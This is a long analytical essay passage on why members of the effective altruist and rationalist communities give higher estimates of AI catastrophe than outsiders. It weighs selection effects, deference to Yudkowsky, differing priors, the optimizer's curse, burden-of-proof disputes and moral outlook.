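Members often say that most people who have really engaged with the arguments accept them. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length an essay in which Philip Trammell explains why this is weak evidence. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who aren't impressed leave. The rest raise objections, hear a second round in reply, and again decide whether to continue. People judge an argument's strength with some random error, so those who stay are disproportionately people who overestimated it. After a few rounds, most of those who remain are believers, even if the later arguments would not have convinced most of those who dropped out.

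Trammell thinks the problem is worse for arguments with many plausible steps. Suppose 1,000 people start hearing a ten-step argument, and at each step 80% of those still listening accept it and the rest leave. About 134 people hear the tenth step and 107 accept it. So 80% of those who heard the whole argument believe it, though 893 of the original 1,000 rejected one of its steps. If everyone had stayed to the end, and each person's reactions to the steps were independent, still only about 107 would have accepted all ten.

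The sceptics look unreasonable to the 107 believers, because each sceptic left over a step that four out of five listeners accept, and the believers can explain to any one of them why the objection fails. The calculation does not depend on whether the claim is true, so the 80% agreement would look the same either way and should barely change anyone's estimate of the odds.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament come fairly close to a group required to hear the arguments in full. The organisers hadn't chosen them for their views on AI, and most stayed for all four months. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction fell slightly, as Trammell's account predicts for people who keep listening past the point where they would normally have left. However, they are only one group, with strong habits of its own.

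In the comments on the LessWrong post, Raemon described taking about four years to accept the case for AI risk, partly because a clever argument can be convincing and still wrong. Reading critics such as Robin Hanson helped persuade Raemon, because they didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thought the selection effect limits how much one can learn from it. I think Raemon's point is strongest when a critic has misstated the argument, which anyone can check. If a critic understands a step and rejects it, believers will usually find the objection weak, because they are the people who accepted that step.

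A commenter called 1a3orn worried that a movement with a bad early argument can end up with fewer good critics, because the argument drives critical people away before they reach the later ones. An abrasive leader has the same effect, since fewer people read the work and it then seems that nobody can refute it. 1a3orn compared this to advance-fee scams, whose implausible stories save scammers time by putting off everyone except the most credulous, but added that a belief system can develop this way whatever its members intend.

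Selective recruitment also lowers the average estimate among outsiders, because machine-learning researchers who become convinced that AI is dangerous may leave for safety work. This effect should be slight because the community is so small. In the example with 10,000 people, selective recruitment lowered the non-members' average from 4.8% to 4.3%, while it raised the members' average to 21%.

### Whether enough people look for the counterarguments

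In January 2023, Nuño Sempere of the forecasting group Samotsvety applied similar reasoning to the arguments themselves. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing convincing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into counterarguments. His own estimate of the probability of doom was around 10%, but he thought that estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong.

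Sempere quoted a discussion within Samotsvety that compared the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Full-time apologists greatly outnumber full-time critics of Christianity, so they can have a ready answer to every common objection, and a fair-minded believer will feel that the Christian side is winning. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and privately puts the risk at one in a million is unlikely to spend years refuting it. If a few such people did, their case might become much stronger. Participants also pointed out that defenders of evolution, who were right, once built up the same kind of resources against creationists. An imbalance of effort makes the apparent balance of arguments less informative, whichever side is correct.

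Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, thought this was a minor effect. His best argument was that the search for arguments has diminishing returns. Even if people put ten times as much effort into finding reasons for worry as reasons for calm, the imbalance would matter much less when they were looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. He said that after decades of debate, the important considerations on both sides are available and readers can weigh them directly. He also thought effective altruists and rationalists were more inclined than apologists to look for flaws in their own case.

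This point has some merit. AI Impacts, which has close ties to both communities, published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* with counterarguments alongside. Well-resourced opponents have also since appeared. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against the pessimists. They have a commercial interest in the answer, which Sempere's imagined full-time sceptics might not have, but they also have the time and motivation to develop their case.

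The reply is less convincing if good counterarguments need specialised knowledge. Sempere's colleagues mentioned neuroscientists, machine-learning engineers and policy experts who hear the case and lose interest. Each might know something useful that would take months to work out properly, and even a careful reader of the existing arguments wouldn't find it there.

#### Incentives inside and outside

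Sempere remarked that Bensinger worked in research communications at MIRI, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to contradict him. Bensinger answered that MIRI had originally wanted to build AGI as fast as possible, which gave it a reason to think AGI was important but not to think it was frightening. Its first big donor, Peter Thiel, had liked its techno-optimism, but within a few years he decided MIRI was too gloomy and stopped giving.

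This is good evidence that money didn't make MIRI's founders worried, but weaker evidence about the people who joined once worried funders existed. Bensinger himself thought that by 2023 effective altruists had an incentive to hold "medium-sized" probabilities of doom, because their leaders and largest funders were very worried. He also thought that in machine learning even 10% might make someone sound crazy. If he is right about both, social pressure could widen the gap by raising members' stated estimates and lowering outsiders'.

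Sempere also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to become more worried about AI, which he took as a sign of social pressure. He argued that isolating people from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to new ideas, including false ones. He quoted a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, as saying that part of the workshops' hidden purpose was to make people scared of AI. Bensinger had attended two of the workshops and saw nothing dishonest in either, though he had heard conflicting accounts of the organisation. He thought there was more social pressure to dismiss the danger outside the communities than to accept it inside them.

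People who move to the Bay Area also meet many people who know the subject well, so the pattern could come from pressure, persuasion or both. Moving there can't directly explain most LessWrong readers' views, because 82.5% of those who answered in the 2023 census had never been to the Californian community in person, and only 5.7% had spent a few years there. It could matter more for professionals, many of whom work in Berkeley.

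An employee of 80,000 Hours suggested that people one step removed from the Bay Area, with estimates of around 5%, had already allowed for some of these problems. If so, Sempere's criticism would apply mainly to the members with the highest estimates.

### Deferring to Yudkowsky

Few people have time to examine every argument about AI, and it is sensible to defer to someone who knows more. In June 2022, after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that people shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's estimates more than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

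Most of the post is about predictions that Garfinkel thought were dramatic and overconfident. Besides the 1999 nanotechnology forecast, they include Yudkowsky's 2001 claim that his small team would probably create an AI beyond human level by around 2008 or 2010. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected that a few programmers with little computing power would find a key insight, and that their AI would then improve itself and transform the world very quickly. AI progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel chose these examples because they were bad, and says a complete review would be more favorable to Yudkowsky.

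Garfinkel was especially concerned about new members, who may defer to famous people without knowing how much others disagree. They might also trust a friend who trusts a colleague who trusts Yudkowsky. Several people who give the same high estimate may therefore have got it from one person. Garfinkel suggested giving weight to the average view of smart people who have thought about AI risk for a reasonable time, but warned that selection effects might lead even this group to overestimate the risk.

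Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that Garfinkel was using the wrong test, because people who break new ground make more large claims, and therefore more visible mistakes, than people who say little. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was overconfident but also one of the best thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject, so others should take the general direction of his views seriously without adopting his numbers. He also said that effective altruism had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and called this much stronger evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post.

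That last argument is weak if members moved toward Yudkowsky's views partly out of deference to him, since their agreement would then be a result of his influence and not an independent check on it. In his reply, Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but said this didn't make his probabilities more reliable. Garfinkel added that the community had already decided to take AI risk seriously, so what mattered now was whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

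Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave an example of why the probability matters. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000, whereas it helps in more than half of futures if the chance is below 50%. Ngo answered that people should defer to a whole worldview, corrected for overconfidence, rather than to its answers on separate questions.

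Ngo's invented numbers also illustrate how much even cautious deference can change an estimate. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of his key claims and other researchers are 10% sure. Someone who halves his confidence to 45% and gives that figure 30% of the weight gets 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%. Ngo was discussing the value of funding Yudkowsky's work, but if members formed their p(doom)s this way, the same numbers would make their estimates about twice as high as the other researchers'.

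Reflecting on the discussion afterwards, Garfinkel wrote that in a second version of the post he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer or defend it more explicitly. The post also does not establish how many people were deferring, since its evidence is his own impression and a few worrying anecdotes.

Members' answers suggest that Yudkowsky's specific estimate hasn't spread very far. MIRI respondents in Bensinger's 2021 survey were far more pessimistic than the others, and few of the 2026 Summit's attendees answered 70% or more. He has probably influenced what members worry about much more than the number they give.

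### Disagreement among members and worry among outsiders

Community members disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe, which counts against the idea that they mostly inherited their views from a few founders. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI would play out and what could go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to it than expected and concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might infer. Barnett and colleagues complained that there was no standard argument to answer and no single text that united the AI safety community.

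Selective joining explains this disagreement better than deference does. A community that attracts people who worry about AI for different reasons will contain members who agree that the danger is serious but disagree about its cause. If it also recruits through charity, blogs and Harry Potter fan fiction, it will have some members who are less worried.

The founders' arguments have also changed. Garfinkel notes that the classic case relied on AI suddenly becoming vastly more capable, which many researchers no longer find convincing. Sempere adds that much of the early thinking predates deep learning, and he isn't sure which of its concerns still apply. Bensinger thinks deep learning makes the danger worse, because developers have little control over what goes on inside the systems they train. Members may have stayed worried because the danger never depended on the original details, or they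 may have kept the conclusion and found new reasons for it. The survey averages would look much the same in either case.

A founder effect less easily explains concern among outsiders. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in a 1960 essay, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, that machines operating at an ever higher level would bring the catastrophe of machine dominance "nearer and nearer". He wrote this four decades before Yudkowsky founded his institute, so people can reach the basic worry without either community, though we can't tell from the warning what probability Wiener would have given. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who came to AI risk from academic machine learning, have given estimates close to the Summit's median.

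It is less clear how independent recent outsiders are. Sempere points out that people in the AI industry may already have absorbed the safety community's concerns, so it is hard to know what they would have thought otherwise. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community's ideas reached newspapers, companies and governments. To the extent that this raised outsiders' estimates, the founders' influence has narrowed the gap between members and outsiders.

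Selective joining can explain why worried people are concentrated in the two communities, but not why they were worried before they joined. In the example with 10,000 people, a thousand already believed the risk was 30%, perhaps because of a sound argument, a gloomy temperament or a film.

### Data that would separate joining from persuasion

The surveys of professionals from 2020, 2021 and 2026 recorded people's estimates after they had joined the field. Measuring selection requires estimates from before they joined. The simplest study would ask a few thousand new computer science students for their p(doom), specifying the event and deadline, and ask the same people again two years later, whether or not they had joined anything.

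Suppose students who later joined the community first put the probability of AI catastrophe at 12%, while the others put it at 4%. Two years later, the joiners were at 21% and the others at 5%. Membership couldn't have caused the original eight-point difference, which existed before anyone joined. The joiners then rose by nine points and the others by one, so membership might explain up to eight points of further difference. It might explain less, since the joiners may have been about to become more worried anyway.

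Programmes with more good applicants than places could control for selective recruitment by choosing among similar applicants by lottery and surveying all of them before and after the programme. The difference between those who got in and those who didn't would show how taking part affects people's estimates. The researchers would also have to follow the people who drop out, because if the least worried leave, the average among those who remain will rise even if nobody changes their mind.

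The LessWrong census could provide something similar more cheaply. In 2023, 166 respondents (30.7%) said they had taken an earlier census. If respondents agreed to use the same private code each year, the organiser could track their estimates over time and compare newcomers with people who had been on LessWrong for a decade.

Surveys would need different questions to distinguish persuasion from deference. Researchers could ask new members for a probability for each step of the argument, then check whether those with higher overall estimates also gave the steps higher probabilities. Surveying the same members before and after a sudden announcement by a respected figure would also help. If a panel survey had been running in the spring of 2022, when Yudkowsky declared that humanity's best hope was to die with dignity, it could have shown whether members raised their estimates within weeks, and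 whether those who did could name an argument that had changed their minds.

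## Shared assumptions about evidence and probability

People who know the same facts and understand the same arguments can still disagree widely about AI risk, because they may start from different probabilities or trust different kinds of evidence. The 2023 adversarial collaboration gave some evidence for this, since its two groups could summarise each other's case but still differed over how far to trust theoretical arguments.

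Under Bayes' theorem, people who interpret evidence the same way can still reach very different probabilities if they start from different ones. Suppose one person starts with odds of 1:999 on an AI catastrophe (a probability of 0.1%) and another starts with 1:9 (10%). Both see the same evidence and agree that it is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Each multiplies their odds by three, so the first ends at 3:999, or 0.3%, and the second at 3:9, or 25%. Both have updated correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from about 10 percentage points to about 25.

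It would take a lot more evidence to bring them closer. After six independent pieces of evidence of that strength, the first person would be at about 42% and the second at about 99%. Arguments about AI are rarely independent, so real people would converge more slowly.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and became a critic of its longtermism, thinks the dispute is mostly about prior probabilities. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast Bio(un)ethical, he said that "all of the disagreement is about priors". When he talks to effective altruists, he said, both sides usually agree within an hour that there isn't much evidence for existential risk from AI. Neither side then has any further reasons to give for why he finds the claim crazy and they find it plausible. He doesn't like stating a number, but when pressed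 he has put total existential risk this century a couple of orders of magnitude below Toby Ord's one in six.

Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the EA Forum as bgarfinkel, noticed the same thing, though he starts from a low probability of catastrophe and needs arguments to raise it. Some very worried people ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. They seem to assume that the probability starts high and that evidence has to lower it. Garfinkel suspects that some of them start near 50%.

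People seldom choose a starting probability deliberately and are more likely to absorb habits of reasoning that have the same effect. Four such habits seem more common in the effective altruist and rationalist communities than outside them. The surveys of members didn't ask about these habits, so the evidence that members share them comes mostly from their writing. Some well-known members reject one or more of them.

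### Trusting an argument that has no track record

Many members think a chain of reasoning about something unprecedented can justify a substantial probability of catastrophe. In their defence, experience is a good guide only when the future resembles the past. An EA Forum post about attitudes in machine learning uses AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as an example. AlphaGo's harmlessness is evidence for the harmlessness of human-level AI only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. The post argues that many researchers act as if they were alike, though few would claim it.

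A commenter on the post described the opposing attitude as conservative epistemology, meaning doubt that abstract theoretical arguments can support strong conclusions without more direct data. The commenter thought Thorstad held this attitude to some extent, and that a laboratory scientist with little patience for philosophy would hold it more strongly. People with this attitude think such arguments provide hardly any evidence, but they aren't necessarily afraid of making extreme predictions.

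Non-members can end up disagreeing greatly with members even if everyone starts with the same probability. Two people might both start at a 1% probability of AI catastrophe and hear the same five arguments for AI risk. If one thinks each argument triples the odds and the other thinks each multiplies them by 1.2, they finish at about 71% and 2.5%.

The commenter also doubted that most machine-learning researchers have a stable belief about the probability of an AI catastrophe. They will give a number when surveyed, but they don't normally consider extinction. If that is right, their median answer of 5% overstates how seriously they take the danger, and they differ from members by more than the surveys suggest.

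*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* describes the dominant approach to existential risk among effective altruists as closer to analytic philosophy than to empirical science, relying mainly on toy models, thought experiments and causal chains. Thorstad complains that too little of this work goes through academic review. He told Pierson and Gibert that the longest defence he could find of one central claim, that AGI would make humanity far safer afterwards, was a forum comment of one or two paragraphs. He replies to papers in journals and major conferences but not to forum posts.

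Thorstad's standard is reasonable for an academic, but it is hard for the arguments to meet. On the podcast, he read a letter from a journal editor who had rejected one of his critical papers, partly because the editor worried that publishing a rebuttal would lend the arguments legitimacy. If editors won't publish criticism of an idea, the idea's absence from their journals is weaker evidence that it is bad.

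Pierson raised a different objection, that true predictions can sound absurd. Anyone who said in 1750 that people would walk on the Moon and eradicate smallpox would have had little evidence to offer. Thorstad answered that what matters is how well people can tell the rare true claim from the many false ones. If one extraordinary claim in 1,000 is true, and a careful reader accepts 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, fewer than 2% of the claims the reader accepts are true. To raise that share to 25%, the reader would have to accept only about one in 370 false claims.

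Effective altruists were warning about pandemics before COVID-19 and about AI before most people took it seriously. Thorstad credits them with the pandemic warning, but says they were mainly predicting pandemics that could end civilisation, which nobody has yet seen. That seems fair. Their record suggests that they are good at noticing which technologies and dangers will become important, but it is much less informative about whether those dangers will be fatal.

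### Preferring the inside view to base rates

Someone who takes the outside view begins with how often similar things have happened. *red teaming existential risk from ai* applies this bluntly, arguing that the base rate for human extinction is zero and that any estimate of the threat from technology should start there. Taken literally, this can't work, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. Any surviving species would also find a base rate of zero for its own extinction.

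Thorstad's version of the argument is more careful. He argues that many species last for millions of years, which implies a very low extinction risk per century. He can name only one mammal that disease has wiped out, a species of rat that lived on a single island. Humans are more numerous, live almost everywhere and can make vaccines.

People who prefer the inside view reply that nobody knows which past events to count. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two sceptics of these estimates, considers the usual candidates of animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of them shows whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Asteroid risk is different because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to larger ones.

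Even with good historical data, extrapolation can be fragile. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits statistical distributions to deaths in past wars to estimate the annual risk that a war kills everybody, and the result depends heavily on the type of distribution. The estimate was 5.02% at the 95th percentile of the results, which the post describes as far too high, while curves fitted only to the deadliest years made the risk extremely small.

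Nick Bostrom argues against relying on very low estimates. If an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, the chance that the analysis is badly wrong may be much greater. If there is a 2% chance that it is wrong, and a 5% chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is about 0.1%, a thousand times the original figure. But as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out, no model can supply the probability that it is itself mistaken. The 2% and the 5% are guesses, and nearly all of the final figure comes from them.

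The lack of a good base rate is a reason to consult the inside view, but it doesn't make the inside view accurate. Garfinkel thinks the existential risk community's worries may partly reflect how hard each danger is to analyse. When people first hear of a possible threat to humanity, they might reasonably give it about a 10% chance of ending badly and still expect that understanding it better would probably make them less worried. If there is a 90% chance that a better understanding would lower their estimate to 1%, then it would have to raise the estimate to 91% the rest of the time for the average to stay at 10%.

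Climate scientists had physical models and historical evidence, which could take them a long way towards that clarity. People estimating the risk from AI have had to rely on loose analogies and ambiguous concepts, so their estimates may have stayed where they started. Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the worry irrational, because somebody who can't yet rule out the 91% case has good reason to work on AI, even if they expect to feel a bit foolish afterwards.

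Thorstad draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war each looked like a plausible cause of human extinction, and each turned out on inspection to be an unlikely one. He thinks this should also lower our estimates for the threats we can't inspect. That inference holds if the same alarmist habits produced all of these fears, but not if the argument about AI rests on separate grounds, such as the difficulty of controlling something more capable than its makers.

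### Stating a number under deep uncertainty

Members commonly think people should give a probability even when they have very little evidence. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to longtermism, argues that refusing to give one effectively treats the probability as zero. We can often be confident that some positive number is better than zero even when we don't know which one.

Stating a probability can also show that a claim is less reassuring than it sounds. Early in 2020, many people wrote that the coronavirus probably wouldn't be a disaster. If they meant there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would wreck the economy and kill hundreds of thousands of people, they should have put that in the headline.

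In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. Thorstad thinks such a range is to be expected if the answers contain a lot of noise and little information. He adds that averaging them doesn't help, since the largest answers dominate the mean.

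A good forecasting record can't show whose estimates of very small risks are right, because a group could overstate those risks for decades and still have an excellent record. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Their scores barely differ because their forecasts differ only for events that almost never happen. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster ahead.

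That problem matters most in the dispute over whether the risk is one in a million or one in a hundred. It matters less for someone who says 25%, because frequent overestimates of that size on ordinary questions would soon be noticeable.

Thorstad prefers methods that don't require a single probability. Some philosophers use a range of probabilities when they are very uncertain, and governments and oil companies planning decades ahead often describe several scenarios without saying how likely each one is. These methods better reflect how little is known, but someone still has to decide how much to spend on each scenario. A range from 0.01% to 30% doesn't help much with that, and whoever decides will probably end up acting on some number within it.

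#### The optimizer's curse

Comparing many uncertain estimates creates another problem, known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose that ten threats to humanity each have a true probability of 0.1%, and that an analyst's estimate of each is equally likely to be ten times too low, correct or ten times too high. The chance that at least one estimate is 1% is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. The top-ranked threat will therefore almost always look ten times as dangerous as it is, even though the analyst was as likely to underestimate each threat as to overestimate it.

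titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, ran a larger version of this as a simulation. With 100 threats of varying danger and typical errors of two orders of magnitude, the median overestimate for the top threat was about 60,000-fold. With only ten threats it was about 1,000-fold. Smaller errors help a lot, because the overestimate falls by a factor of roughly 100 for each order of magnitude that the analyst removes from the typical error.

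The curse is worst for speculative dangers. In another simulation, titotal gave the well-understood half of the threats errors of one order of magnitude and the speculative half errors of two. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. For comparison, Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

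These results depend a good deal on the simulation's assumptions about real threats. Each threat's true probability of destroying humanity is at least one in ten million, and threats become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in that probability. About one threat in 100,000 is therefore more than 1% likely to destroy humanity, and a list of 100 threats has about a 0.1% chance of containing one. Worried members would reject those assumptions, so the simulation can't show that they are wrong. titotal considers this distribution the weakest part of the model.

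A commenter objected that nobody picked AI by ranking 100 threats with random errors. The commenter said that several people had independently seen AI as dangerous before anyone put numbers on it, and that evidence about real systems has accumulated since. titotal had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that researchers ask people for their p(doom) from AI rather than from supervolcanoes because somebody earlier ranked AI as a serious threat, and that later estimates may have inherited that person's error.

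The curse could help explain the gap between members and outsiders if members chose AI by comparing dangers and outsiders didn't. That seems partly true, since effective altruists do compare causes and most machine-learning researchers went into AI for other reasons. The explanation fits the early rationalists less well, because they were already building an organisation around AI before effective altruists began ranking causes.

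### Who carries the burden of proof

Members who worry about AI often say that people who think it will be safe should have to show it. The EA Forum post about machine learning defends this by distinguishing conservative predictions from conservative decisions, using a 2001 example from Yudkowsky. A conservative revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes half as many drivers as expected, while a conservative engineering design allows for ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. By the same reasoning, a modest forecast of what AI will be able to do is a conservative prediction, but relying on it to decide how much safety is needed would be reckless.

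The post adds that there may never be a clear warning before AGI. Any early sign of danger will be open to dispute, so people who wait for proof may wait too long.

This is a good reason to make AI developers demonstrate safety, but not to hold a high p(doom). The engineer doesn't expect ten times as many trucks. Someone could put the risk at 1% and still want strict safety tests, as at least one sceptic in the 2023 collaboration might have. If members use the engineer's assumptions in their forecasts, their estimates will be too high, even if the policies they support are sensible.

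People can also make the reverse mistake. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many people, including epidemiologists, said there was no good evidence that masks helped, and didn't recommend wearing them anyway. The commenter who defended conservative epistemology thought that not recommending masks was too conservative even for people who predict conservatively, since they had presumably considered that masks might help.

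*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that anyone who uses a high estimate to justify limits on AI has to defend the number, because governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A reader replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. The essay also says that restrictions would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that if the risk is so difficult to estimate.

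The dispute between Thorstad and Chappell is more directly about probability. Thorstad thinks a strong and implausible claim shouldn't be given even a 1% probability until someone has argued for it at length. He argues that people can invent endless stories about the future, such as one in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and that most of these stories must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. Chappell agrees that the carol story is absurd but doesn't think the claims Thorstad dismisses are anything like it. He also thinks neither side can presume its own starting point is correct and leave the other to disprove it.

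Chappell seems right about this last point. Requiring more evidence for the implausible claim is useful only when people agree which claim is implausible. A worried member thinks it would be strange for humans to stay in control of something much smarter than they are, while Thorstad finds it strange to think that robots will kill us, so each can sincerely ask the other to provide evidence first.

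Some people hope to avoid the problem by distrusting extreme probabilities. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead as saying that it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability that humans survive for a billion years. That is sensible for such a vague and distant question, but less helpful for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100, because 1% and 30% would both count as moderate answers.

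### Whether moral outlook matters

Members may also have different moral views from outsiders. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 63.9% of the 532 people who answered leaned towards consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Another 16.2% leaned towards virtue ethics and 5.5% towards deontology, which puts duties and rules first. *2022 Survey Results* reported a similar consequentialist share of 61.7%. The surveys of AI researchers don't give a comparable figure.

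In principle, someone's moral views shouldn't affect how likely they think a catastrophe is. Two people could have the same p(doom), both believing that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction. If one counts only the people alive today and the other also counts a trillion people who might live later, the second sees more than a hundred times as much at stake, and they will probably disagree about how much to spend on prevention.

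Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that under a range of assumptions, a high estimate of existential risk tends to weaken the moral case for acting to reduce it. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If that risk is 20%, humanity can expect about five centuries, including this one, provided it survives this one. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about a twentieth of a century. If the risk is 1%, humanity can expect about a hundred centuries, and the same reduction is worth one century.

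The calculation changes if the danger is temporary. Some longtermists believe it is, because a well-behaved AGI could protect people from later threats. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that for this argument to work, the risk would have to fall by orders of magnitude within roughly 10 to 20 centuries. So longtermists who wanted to make AI seem important would have to argue that the danger is temporary, not just exaggerate it.

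Moral outlook could still affect stated probabilities indirectly. Consequentialists who care about future generations have a reason to study a danger that others would dismiss as remote, and some will find the arguments convincing. A commenter on the EA Forum argued that stories about doom attract recruits to effective altruism and so give the movement an incentive to spread them.

Values matter more directly when a question defines catastrophe by how bad the outcome is, as Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey did. If someone sees a 30% chance that AI permanently takes control, that adds 30 points to their p(doom) if they think every such future would be terrible, but only 15 if they think half would be good. One EA Forum participant wrote that they were largely comfortable with humans losing power to AI and would accept somewhat more AI risk for faster progress. They thought these differences in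 values mattered at least as much as whether their risk estimate matched the community's median.

In that example, moral views could lower a consequentialist's estimate, so consequentialism does not necessarily raise p(doom). Someone who cares about total happiness, regardless of who has it, may be less upset if AI replaces humanity than someone who thinks people have a special claim to run their own affairs.

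The published results don't show whether consequentialists give higher estimates than other members, but the 2023 census asked about both moral views and catastrophe, so its data could give a rough answer. If everybody had answered both questions, comparing the 340 consequentialists with the other 192 people could detect a difference of about six percentage points. That year's catastrophe question had a contradictory heading, which would make the answer less reliable, and it covered disasters of every kind, not only those from AI.
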